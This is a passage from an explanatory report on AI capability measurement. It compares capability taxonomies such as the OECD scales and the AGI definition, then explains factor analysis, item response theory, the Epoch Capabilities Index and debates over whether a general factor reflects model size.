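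Burnell and colleagues interpret these profiles cautiously. A system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle in some real situations, while one above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample in every faculty. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would still need further scrutiny, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. These are only proposals for reading a profile so far, since the paper's three profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate for producing such profiles, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and are working with academics on new ones.

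A percentile can also hide how well a system does in absolute terms. If almost every adult recognises at least 99% of everyday objects in photographs, a system that recognises 97% would rank near the bottom, even though it rarely makes a mistake. On a task where most people do badly, a system could reach the 90th percentile and still fail most of the time. An employer would therefore need the success rate as well as the rank.

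The OECD's scales each have five levels, from problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with a search engine, to performance that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. Experts choose the highest level at which AI performs reliably. The OECD would prefer to use formal tests that both humans and AI systems have taken, but these don't exist for many abilities, such as creativity and social interaction, so the experts weigh whatever evidence is available, including competitions and studies of single systems. The chosen level describes the whole field, so a particular system may fall short of it.

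The experts finalised their ratings in November 2024 and placed AI between levels 2 and 3 on all nine scales. Two years later, these ratings are a poor guide to the best systems. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, and its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists keeping the indicators current as a priority for that year. Even with updates, a 3 for language and a 3 for vision may not represent the same achievement, because some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* already compares the levels with what occupations require, and finds that AI comes closest in routine information processing and administrative work.

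Fang and colleagues used their taxonomy to classify research papers rather than to score systems. They covered 15,934 papers on language models from four AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. About 22% of the papers directly studied the meaning of language and 21% studied reasoning, while six of the 14 domains each appeared in fewer than 2%. Coverage within the domains was also narrow. In ten of them, a single subskill featured in at least 90% of the papers. These figures are useful evidence of which capabilities researchers neglect, but they don't show whether models have those capabilities.

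| List | Source of the categories | How a system gets a score | What the score claims | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Human psychology and the abilities people use at work | Experts choose a level from 1 to 5 on nine scales | The level that AI as a field reaches reliably | Levels 2 to 3 in November 2024 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | CHC theory and human test batteries | Points for passing tests, up to 10% for each of ten abilities | How much of a well-educated adult's cognitive range the system has | GPT-4 27%, GPT-5 57% |
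| Burnell and colleagues | Psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science | Share of a human sample that the system outperforms on each of ten faculties | Where the system ranks among adults | Profiles of three hypothetical systems |
| Fang and colleagues | Textbooks and research on cognition and its development | No score | Nothing about a particular system | A map of 15,934 papers |

### Objections to the AGI percentage

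Critics soon questioned how Hendrycks and colleagues calculate their single percentage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average can hide the complete absence of one ability behind great strength in another. It proposes combining the results from a range of averaging rules, from the ordinary average to stricter rules that give weaknesses more weight. These rules belong to the same family of means as ADeLe's simple formula. According to a forum post on the proposal, *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, GPT-5 then scores about 24% instead of 58%, the total the critics quote, which differs slightly from the original.

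Much of this drop comes from one zero. With the ten published scores, the ordinary average is 57% and the power mean with exponent 0.5 is 49%, but the geometric mean is zero because GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. If it earned one of the ten points available there, the ordinary average would rise from 57% to 58%, and the geometric mean would rise from zero to 49%. The lower figure is therefore no more neutral than the higher one, because it reflects the view that long-term memory is close to indispensable. That view is plausible for an employee but much less so for a system that answers isolated questions.

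Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded part of the point. They warn that the total could mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but could not store memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. They also compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts. If that comparison is right, adding up points is the wrong way to calculate the total.

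The total also depends on how the list divides abilities. The CHC table in *A minimal dynamical model* treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. If they had merged the two and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61% with the same answers. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, take the original score of 57% to mean that AI is halfway to AGI and that the rest will mostly require ordinary research and engineering. Khoja also co-wrote the definition. Their forecast may be right, but the score is weak evidence for it, because the remaining points may be much harder to gain.

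Another dispute concerns tools. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for a system's use of one strength to make up for another weakness, such as searching a database because its memory is unreliable. They switch off external tools when testing long-term memory. *A Bad Definition of AGI*, a forum post from October 2025, asks why they don't also ban step-by-step written reasoning, which arguably uses a strength in writing to make up for weak logic. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode that sometimes reasons this way.

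The definition gives no general rule for which aids to allow, but it does explain why search is a poor replacement for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a search tool retrieves stored facts, whereas memory grows with experience. Very long inputs can substitute for memory for a while, but they are expensive and fail on tasks that take days or weeks. The forum post also describes a hypothetical mind made of several parts that are stupid alone but intelligent together. A test that disconnects the parts would miss that intelligence.

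Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people will use. They acknowledge that if a system looks up the date of a battle, the test measures its ability to search, not its memory. They propose deciding which tools to allow for each test and giving the human participants the same ones. Testing the whole system is clearly more useful for a company choosing a product, but researchers who want to know what a model lacks will often need to switch the tools off.

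*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) assesses the AGI definition more favourably. Because psychologists fixed the ten domains beforehand, nobody can quietly drop those in which a favoured system does badly. However, the definition doesn't specify whether performing when prompted is enough. Good coverage of the ten domains also doesn't show that a system can handle conditions unlike those in the tests.

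### What the disagreement between lists shows

Theory of mind has a different place in each list. In the AGI definition, it is part of on-the-spot reasoning and is worth 2% of the total score. DeepMind and the OECD treat social abilities as a whole category, and Fang and colleagues have one domain for theory of mind and another for social interaction. A system that cannot understand people could therefore still score 98% on the AGI definition if this weakness didn't affect its other results, but it would probably have an obvious gap in one of the ten faculties on DeepMind's list.

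All four lists cover reasoning or problem solving, as well as memory and perception in some form. They differ most in how finely they divide these abilities and in whether they include social skills, creativity, speed and physical action. So the study of human cognition provides many good candidates, but it doesn't determine a single list. The capabilities can still be real, just as a country can be divided into regions in several useful ways. But a count of capabilities, or a total that weights them equally, partly reflects how the researchers chose to divide them.

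One way to choose between lists is to compare their forecasts. The ADeLe Team considers DeepMind's framework better grounded than the AGI definition, but argues that neither can explain or predict much because they lack general scales of demand. The accounting firm, for example, might know that a system is at the 80th percentile for attention but not how much attention its invoices require. The team objects that the OECD relies on experts to assign levels, whereas ADeLe derives abilities from actual results. It still considers the OECD's simpler method a useful complement, especially for policymakers.

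This objection applies more to the scoring rules than to the categories. Researchers could write demand scales for DeepMind's faculties and use them to rate test items, as Zhou and colleagues did for the capabilities they took from earlier work.

Burnell and colleagues also have a different aim, which is to measure AI systems' progress towards matching the full range of human cognition. They want human baselines because they consider this a milestone and because earlier attempts to measure progress towards it lacked robust comparisons with people. They call their taxonomy a practical starting point, not a definitive account of cognition, and expect AI systems to develop capabilities that don't fit it. They say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance, and they don't offer the profile as a substitute for testing a system on the job it will do.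 Their human data could also help ADeLe, whose levels are based on a rule of thumb about how many people can solve an item.

The ADeLe Team concedes that the initial taxonomy matters little, provided researchers then build predictive models, and this applies to all of these lists. Researchers can drop a dimension if the data show it is useless, but data on the listed dimensions can't reveal one that nobody thought to rate. It is therefore safer to begin with too many candidates than too few, which favours a long list like the one by Fang and colleagues. However, rating ADeLe's 16,108 items on all 91 subskills in that list would take about 1.5 million ratings, five times as many as Zhou and colleagues collected.

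## Finding capabilities in tables of model scores

Researchers who use factor analysis start from the scores and name the capabilities afterwards, so they can find a capability that ratings on a fixed list would miss because nobody thought to include it.

This order makes sense for AI systems because nobody yet knows how their abilities divide. Categories such as reading and reasoning come from studies of people, who have similar brains and learn similar things in a similar order. Language models learn very differently, so their abilities may divide in ways that have no name in psychology. A researcher who sorts every test into human categories beforehand could easily miss these divisions.

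Test labels can also be wrong. The forum post *A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks* groups benchmarks by model scores instead of by their questions. It starts with 577 models and 50 benchmarks, on the premise that two benchmarks probably measure similar things if the same models do well and badly on both. For example, GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where a photograph was taken, could test general knowledge or visual reasoning, and the scores may show which kind of test it resembles more.

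The groupings sometimes surprise researchers. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) labelled recognising toxic comments as reading comprehension, but its scores grouped with those for mathematics problems. Burnell later led DeepMind's work on ten cognitive faculties, but this earlier study derived its abilities from the data. Burnell and colleagues also suggest that if a few abilities explain most results, evaluators could replace dozens of tests with a handful of well-chosen ones.

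### From scores to factors

Suppose 200 models take four tests: one on stories, one on news reports, one on algebra and one on geometry. The analyst first subtracts each test's average from its scores and divides the results by the test's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. This puts the scores on a common scale, so a hard test with scores between 5% and 15% counts as much as an easy one with scores between 60% and 95%.

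Next, the analyst calculates the correlation between every pair of tests across the 200 models:

| | Stories | News | Algebra | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| News | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Algebra | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Geometry | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, but the two reading tests agree much more with each other than with the mathematics tests.

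To find how many dimensions are needed to describe the table, the analyst looks for weighted sums of the test scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Each sum is a *principal component*. Its *eigenvalue* is the amount of variation it captures, scaled so that each test contributes 1 and the total for the four tests is 4.

The first component here is the sum of all four tests. Every row of the table has the same total, so this component's eigenvalue is that total, 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.6. The second component is the reading tests minus the mathematics tests, with an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.0. The other two components are the difference between the two reading tests and the difference between the two mathematics tests, each with an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The first two components therefore capture 3.6 of the 4 units of variance, or 90%.

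Analysts use various rules to decide how many dimensions to keep. Under Kaiser's rule, they keep those with an eigenvalue above 1, since a useful dimension should capture more variation than a single test does. In the example, the second eigenvalue is exactly 1. If the correlations between reading and mathematics were 0.39, it would be 1.02 and the rule would give two dimensions, but at 0.41 it would be 0.98 and the rule would give one. In *parallel analysis*, analysts compare the eigenvalues with those from a table of random numbers of the same size and keep only the dimensions whose eigenvalues are larger.

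The analyst then calculates the *loadings*, which measure how strongly each test is linked to each component. In the example, every test loads 0.81 on the first component. On the second, the reading tests load 0.50 and the mathematics tests −0.50. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the component captures, so the first component captures 65% of each test's variation and the second captures 25%.

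### One solution, several readings

These loadings suggest one general ability plus a contrast, which separates models that are relatively better at reading from models that are relatively better at mathematics. But they also allow another reading. If the two loadings of each test are its coordinates on a map, the analyst can turn the axes of the map without moving any of the tests. This is *rotation*. Turning the axes by 45 degrees produces the last two columns of this table:

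| Test | General ability | Contrast | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| News | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Algebra | 0.81 | −0.50 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Geometry | 0.81 | −0.50 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

In the second version, there seem to be two abilities, reading and mathematics, and no general one. Both versions capture 90% of the variation and give the same prediction for every model on every test. For example, a model that is one standard deviation above average in reading and average in mathematics is predicted to score 0.92 standard deviations above average on stories and 0.22 above average on algebra. In the first version, the same model is 0.71 standard deviations above average on both the general ability and the contrast, which gives the same two predictions.

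The scores can't show which rotation of the factors is right, because every rotation fits them equally well. Spearman and Thurstone had much the same disagreement about human test scores. Analysts usually choose a rotation in which each test loads strongly on one factor and weakly on the rest, because such factors are easier to name. That is a good reason to prefer one description, but it isn't evidence that two factors are separate abilities in the model. Better evidence would come from outside the table, for example if a change in training improved one ability and not the other.

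Another weakness of principal components is that they mix variation specific to one test with variation the tests share. In the example, they therefore imply a correlation of 0.90 between the two reading tests, when the actual correlation is 0.80. Factor analysis corrects this by separating out the part of each test's variation that is specific to that test. If this part is 20% for every test, loadings of 0.77 and ±0.45 reproduce all the correlations exactly.

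The same correlations also fit two other descriptions. The first has two abilities correlated at 0.5, with each test loading 0.89 on one and zero on the other. Analysts get this kind of solution from an *oblique* rotation, which lets the axes meet at an angle other than 90 degrees. The second is a *bifactor* model, in which every test loads 0.63 on a general ability and 0.63 on a separate factor for its subject, either reading or mathematics. Researchers who prefer different descriptions may therefore report different numbers of abilities from identical scores.

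The last step is to name each factor after the tests with the highest loadings. The name doesn't affect the calculation, but readers will remember it, and if two analysts name the same factor differently, their readers may draw different conclusions about what the models can do.

### One factor, three or eight

The 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues was, to their knowledge, the first to look for the structure of language models' capabilities in this way. They used 27 of the 34 tasks in HELM, a large collection of language tasks, leaving out those that had missing data, no clear cognitive basis or a near-duplicate. The 29 models were mostly from 2020 to 2022, such as GPT-3 and BLOOM. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Using a method that balances fit against simplicity, they identified three factors, which together explained 82% of the variation. They named these comprehension,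 reasoning and language modelling (the ability to predict the next word of a text).

The three factors nevertheless fit the data poorly. Two common measures of fit, the CFI and the RMSEA, were 0.70 and 0.26, while researchers usually want a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of 0.08 or less. Factors can explain a large share of the variation and still fit poorly, because fit statistics measure how well the factors reproduce the individual correlations between tasks. The 27 tasks have 351 such correlations, and 29 models are very few from which to estimate them. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples and again found three factors, with mostly the same tasks in each.

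A second method doesn't correct for an unusual set of models, though. On the reasoning factor, two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored 3.11 and 3.58, and no other model scored above 1.04. Those two account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. So the link between toxic comments and mathematics may exist only because OpenAI had made the same two models good at both. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the pair stood out because they were the largest models in the set that had been through *instruction tuning*, extra training in following users' requests.

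The separation between reasoning and language modelling has better support, because the two factors also relate differently to how the models were trained. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). If both factors reflected a single ability, instruction tuning should have moved them in the same direction.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used far more models. The ADeLe Team notes that Ilić's first version found only a general factor. The revised version, which uses scores from March 2024, reached a more complicated result. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from CHC theory: reasoning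 with unfamiliar problems, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects.

The tests correlated with one another at 0.73 on average, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people. Ilić and Gignac think this is partly because the tests were more reliable than human tests, and acknowledge that a narrow choice of tests may have inflated the general factor. Nine of the 12 tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, so a shared format may also have contributed.

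Their planned model, which placed a general ability above the four CHC abilities, failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Models with one or two ordinary factors also fitted poorly. They settled on a bifactor model. In this model, all 12 tests load on a general factor, which explains 65.6% of the variation, and the reading and knowledge tests also load on a second, weaker factor. The bifactor model had a CFI of 0.984 and an RMSEA of 0.089.

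A list borrowed from psychology predicted four abilities, but the scores didn't support that division, which is a good example of what discovery can contribute. The factor model that replaced it is less secure, because Ilić and Gignac designed it after seeing the earlier attempts fail. They also allowed three pairs of tests to be related for reasons outside the factors, one of them because the software indicated that this would improve the fit. The good fit therefore needs to be confirmed on other language models.

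In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) widened the range of tests instead. They ran 60 instruction-tuned models from 24 families on 44 tasks, including summarization, dialogue, legal and medical questions, and graduate-level science. They averaged each task's results over three prompts and used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to judge written answers.

They kept eight factors, based on Kaiser's rule and a target of explaining 85% of the variation. Two language models then proposed names for the factors from short summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. The eight factors were general language understanding; entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and bias; comprehension of long documents; following instructions; questions about specialist fields; social and ethical judgement; precision; and graduate-level reasoning.

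Some of these groupings cut across the usual categories. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but GPQA loaded on graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA on the comprehension of long documents. Mathematics problems shared the precision factor with a task about faithful summaries, perhaps because a small error can make the answer wrong in both. The profiles also distinguished two models with almost equal ratings, 1322 and 1316, on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number of factors. Kaiser's rule is lenient for a table of this size, since even 44 unrelated tests taken by 60 models would usually produce a largest eigenvalue above 3 by chance.

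In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, filling in missing scores from those of similar models. The first component captured about half of the variation and had a positive weight on every benchmark that Burnham lists. The second, the "Claudiness" of the title, was borderline distinguishable from chance in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights for agentic tasks, in which a model operates a computer or plays a long game, and negative weights for video, visual physics and very hard mathematics.

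Burnham first read this component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and also bad at mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest all came from OpenAI. "Claudiness" describes a real difference between products, but no list of capabilities based on human psychology would include it.

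| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis, oblique rotation | Three correlated factors, 82% of variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Bifactor model | General factor, 65.6% of variation, plus reading and knowledge |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis, uncorrelated factors | Eight factors |
| Burnham | Those with at least eight scores | Epoch's benchmarks from 2023 onwards | Principal components | One component with about half of the variation, and a borderline second |

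### How far the studies agree

The different numbers of factors, which the ADeLe Team treats as conflicting results, partly reflect the choice of description, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. Burnell and colleagues used an oblique rotation, which spreads any general capability across several factors, so that it appears only as correlations between them. These ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. Ilić and Gignac built a general factor into their final model. Burnham reported unrotated components, and because the first had only positive weights, the second had to have both positive and negative weights. An analyst could probably rotate "general capability plus Claudiness" into one factor for agentic work and another for mathematics and vision.

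All of these studies are consistent with a strong common dimension plus additional ones. The additional dimensions differ between studies, largely because the studies use different tests. Burnell and colleagues included no agentic tasks, for example, so their analysis could not find a factor for agentic work. However, one additional dimension, Claudiness, has reappeared in newer models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports the pattern in most generations of Claude, although the gap in mathematics may be closing. Lee's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also fits the pattern, with Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable ahead in software engineering.

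The common dimension has two possible explanations. In what Burnham calls the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Scores rise together in both worlds. Model size may also contribute, since larger models tend to do better on most tests.

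The difference matters to the accounting firm because in the deep world, a model with a high general score should be good at checking invoices even if its developer never thought about them, while in the contingent world, someone has to have trained it on similar work. Burnham considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be whether scores on an unusual benchmark follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual.

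### Separating ability from difficulty

Ordinary factor analysis can also group tests by how easy they are rather than by what they measure. Maimon and colleagues found that a test on paraphrases from the news and a test on legal contracts loaded on the same factor, and they suggest this was because both were easy for the models. An easy test, on which most models score near the top, separates only the weakest models from the rest. Two easy tests will therefore correlate more with each other than with a hard test, even if all three require the same ability.

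Item response theory avoids this by giving each item a difficulty of its own. For a model with ability *a* and an item with difficulty *d*, it uses the same kind of curve as ADeLe, with a slope *s*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*a* − *d*))).

The chance is again 50% when ability equals difficulty. When ability exceeds difficulty by 1, the chance is 73% with a slope of 1 and 95% with a slope of 3, so an item with a steeper slope separates stronger models from weaker ones more sharply. The analyst doesn't know the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer starts with guesses and adjusts them until the predicted results match the observed ones as closely as possible.

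The same idea works for whole benchmarks, and it allows comparisons between models that were tested on different sets of them. Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. Its ability is then 1 above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 2 apart. Model B was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50%. Its ability therefore equals that benchmark's difficulty, which is 1 above model A's ability and 2 above the easy benchmark's difficulty. The formula predicts that B would score 88% on the easy benchmark.

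### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, only about a fifth of what a full table would contain, but enough models had taken several benchmarks to link everything together. Their formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* its slope. The method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

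The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change any prediction. Epoch AI therefore fixed two points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch later moved to a Bayesian version. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

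The ECI's single general capability is an assumption, not a finding from the data. Ho and colleagues say that the assumption is false and that they chose it to see whether the simplest version would be informative. It worked quite well. The formula explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% among those with more than 25. The index also tracked METR's measure of how long a task a model can handle, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks.

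The errors also show differences between model families. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch now also calculates separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 160. These indexes provide some of the detail missing from a single score, but people chose the domains, so they are closer to a short predefined list than to discovered factors.

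Ho and colleagues point out that when they use whole benchmarks instead of single items, splitting a benchmark into two equally difficult halves would make it count almost twice as much, even though no question had changed. They accepted this because results for individual items are often unavailable, and a wide range of benchmarks lets them compare models over a much longer period. Their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also uncertain, and probably too high, because hardly any model has done well on them yet.

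According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Lee put GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, just behind Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In November 2026, Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than that between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later that month, Hong listed GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 at the top.

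Small gaps in these rankings mean little. The newsletter gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 169, three points more than Lee gave it. Epoch recalculates all scores together when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. The uncertainty in a score is often about that large too. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, which overlaps with the interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.6.

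### A check against pretraining loss

AI companies have another general measure of their models that doesn't depend on benchmarks, called *pretraining loss*. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use it to set limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

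Anthropic supported this with its own version of the ECI. The online reference page *Epoch AI* says this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, at 0.88, but scored only 137.

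These figures support the division between predicting text and reasoning that Burnell and colleagues found in much older models. The match isn't exact, because they tested finished models, while pretraining loss is measured before a model's second stage of training. But both comparisons suggest that developers can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text.

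## Fitting factors to a structure assumed in advance

Researchers can combine the two approaches by starting with a theory of which capabilities each test requires, then using models' results to check the theory or estimate those capabilities. Ilić and Gignac did this with four abilities from CHC theory, and the scores didn't support that division. The negative result was useful because researchers can hardly improve a list of capabilities unless results can contradict it.

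The theory can take several forms. In confirmatory factor analysis, it is a claim about which tests share a factor. In a diagnostic model, it is a table of the skills each item needs. In a Bayesian measurement model, it is formulas that connect abilities with features of a task, such as the distance to a goal.

### Checking a structure against the correlations

In exploratory factor analysis, a computer estimates the loading of every test on every factor. In *confirmatory factor analysis*, the analyst sets some of these loadings to zero beforehand. In the earlier example of four tests, tests of the same subject correlate at 0.8 and tests of different subjects at 0.4. An analyst who thinks reading and mathematics are separate abilities lets the stories and news tests load only on reading, and the algebra and geometry tests only on mathematics.

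The computer then finds the loadings and the correlation between the two abilities that best reproduce the table. Here the loadings are 0.89 and the correlation is 0.5. These values imply a correlation of about 0.8 (0.89 × 0.89) between the two reading tests, and about 0.4 (0.89 × 0.5 × 0.89) between a reading test and a mathematics test. The fixed zeros also solve the rotation problem, because rotating the axes would give the reading tests a nonzero loading on mathematics.

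Another analyst might believe that stories and algebra require one ability, and news and geometry another. Tests of the same ability would then correlate at only 0.4, while stories and news, which supposedly require different abilities, correlate at 0.8. To fit these correlations, the two abilities would have to correlate at 2, which is impossible, so this theory is wrong.

A good fit supports the assumed structure less strongly than a bad fit counts against it, because other structures may fit equally well, as the bifactor model does for the same table. The analyst therefore has to compare several plausible structures, preferably on answers not used in the fitting.

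Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *AI Cartography*, using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Hugging Face closed to new models in March 2025. The leaderboard covers six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. Since these contain far too many items to analyse at once, the researchers repeatedly drew small samples of items, fitted six structures to each sample and averaged the results. They scored predictions of held-out answers by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

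| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA, lower is better) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability that acts through six benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor: a general ability plus six unrelated ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

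The most flexible structure (last row) fitted the data best but predicted held-out answers poorly, probably because it also fitted chance patterns in the sample. Hardy and colleagues prefer the ordinary bifactor model, which both fitted and predicted well. But a model with six unrelated abilities predicted equally well, so the evidence for a general ability comes from the correlations and not from better predictions.

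Hardy and colleagues also assigned items to benchmarks at random and fitted the structures again, a check that most factor studies lack. The flexible structures still fitted well, so their good fit is poor evidence that the benchmarks correspond to real capabilities. Every structure also underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks were related.

One possible reason is that all six structures take their categories from the leaderboard, not from a theory of cognition. None has a factor shared by some benchmarks but not others, such as a mathematical ability that helps with both the mathematics benchmark and the science questions. Confirmatory analysis can show that a structure is inadequate, but the analyst still has to think of a better one.

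The choice of structure can change which models rank highest. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by general ability, after allowing for differences in size, tuning and contributor, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. About 90% stayed in the top 10%. A company could therefore use the leaderboard to make a shortlist, but not to pick the best model.

### Is the general factor just model size?

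Larger models usually score higher on general factors. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and a model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. For their second factor, reading and knowledge, the correlation was only 0.11. Hardy and colleagues also found that the general factor rose steadily with size. Of their six benchmark factors, only the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose much. The factor for following instructions depended on how developers had tuned a model, not on its size.

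Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that these general factors are stand-ins for model size. Psychologists' methods leave size out because they were developed for people, who have no equivalent of a parameter count. Kearns analyzed how 4,395 models from the same leaderboard scored on 19 reasoning subtasks, such as tracking shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm. A parallel analysis suggested five factors. In an ordinary exploratory model, one of them explained 72% of the subtasks' shared variance. Model size accounted for nearly half of the variance between models on this factor (R² = 0.474).

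Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, changes two things. It treats size as a cause of every capability:

capability = *w* × log(number of parameters) + remainder,

where *w* is the effect of size on that capability. It also rescales the scores, because success rates rise along an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of guessing. Leaving out two constants, the formula is

rescaled score = ln((score − chance) / (1 − score)).

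On a subtask with two answer options, chance accuracy is 50%. A score of 75% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.39 and 97% becomes 2.75. An improvement from 90% to 97% therefore counts about as much as one from 75% to 90%.

This model has no dominant factor. Its three largest factors explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. One is strongest on counting and simple parsing, another on sarcasm and common-sense judgements about causes, and the smallest on tracking several steps. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the ordinary model was illusory and that adding size revealed this.

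Kearns's own comparison points to a different explanation:

| Model | Size as a cause | Rescaled scores | Largest factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor model | No | No | 72%, 16% |
| Rescaling alone | No | Yes | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Structured capabilities model | Yes | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Rescaling alone gives almost the same split, so the size term is not what removed the dominant factor. The three new factors are still related to size, with R² values of 0.379, 0.554 and 0.416. Because Kearns lets the factors correlate, a general ability could still be present in the correlations between them, as in the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues.

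The size term did improve two measures that reward fit and penalise complexity, but the CFI, which has no such penalty, fell slightly from 0.984 to 0.978. A model's size helps to explain its scores, but that doesn't make the general factor an illusion. In a school with pupils aged six to sixteen, age would predict reading scores very well, but the test would still measure reading.

A better check is to remove the effect of model size and see what remains, as Kearns did in a preliminary analysis. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.7 to 9.3, out of a total of 19. Most of the common dimension remained, so it can't all be a stand-in for parameter count, though some of it may reflect the amount of training data, which parameter count doesn't capture.

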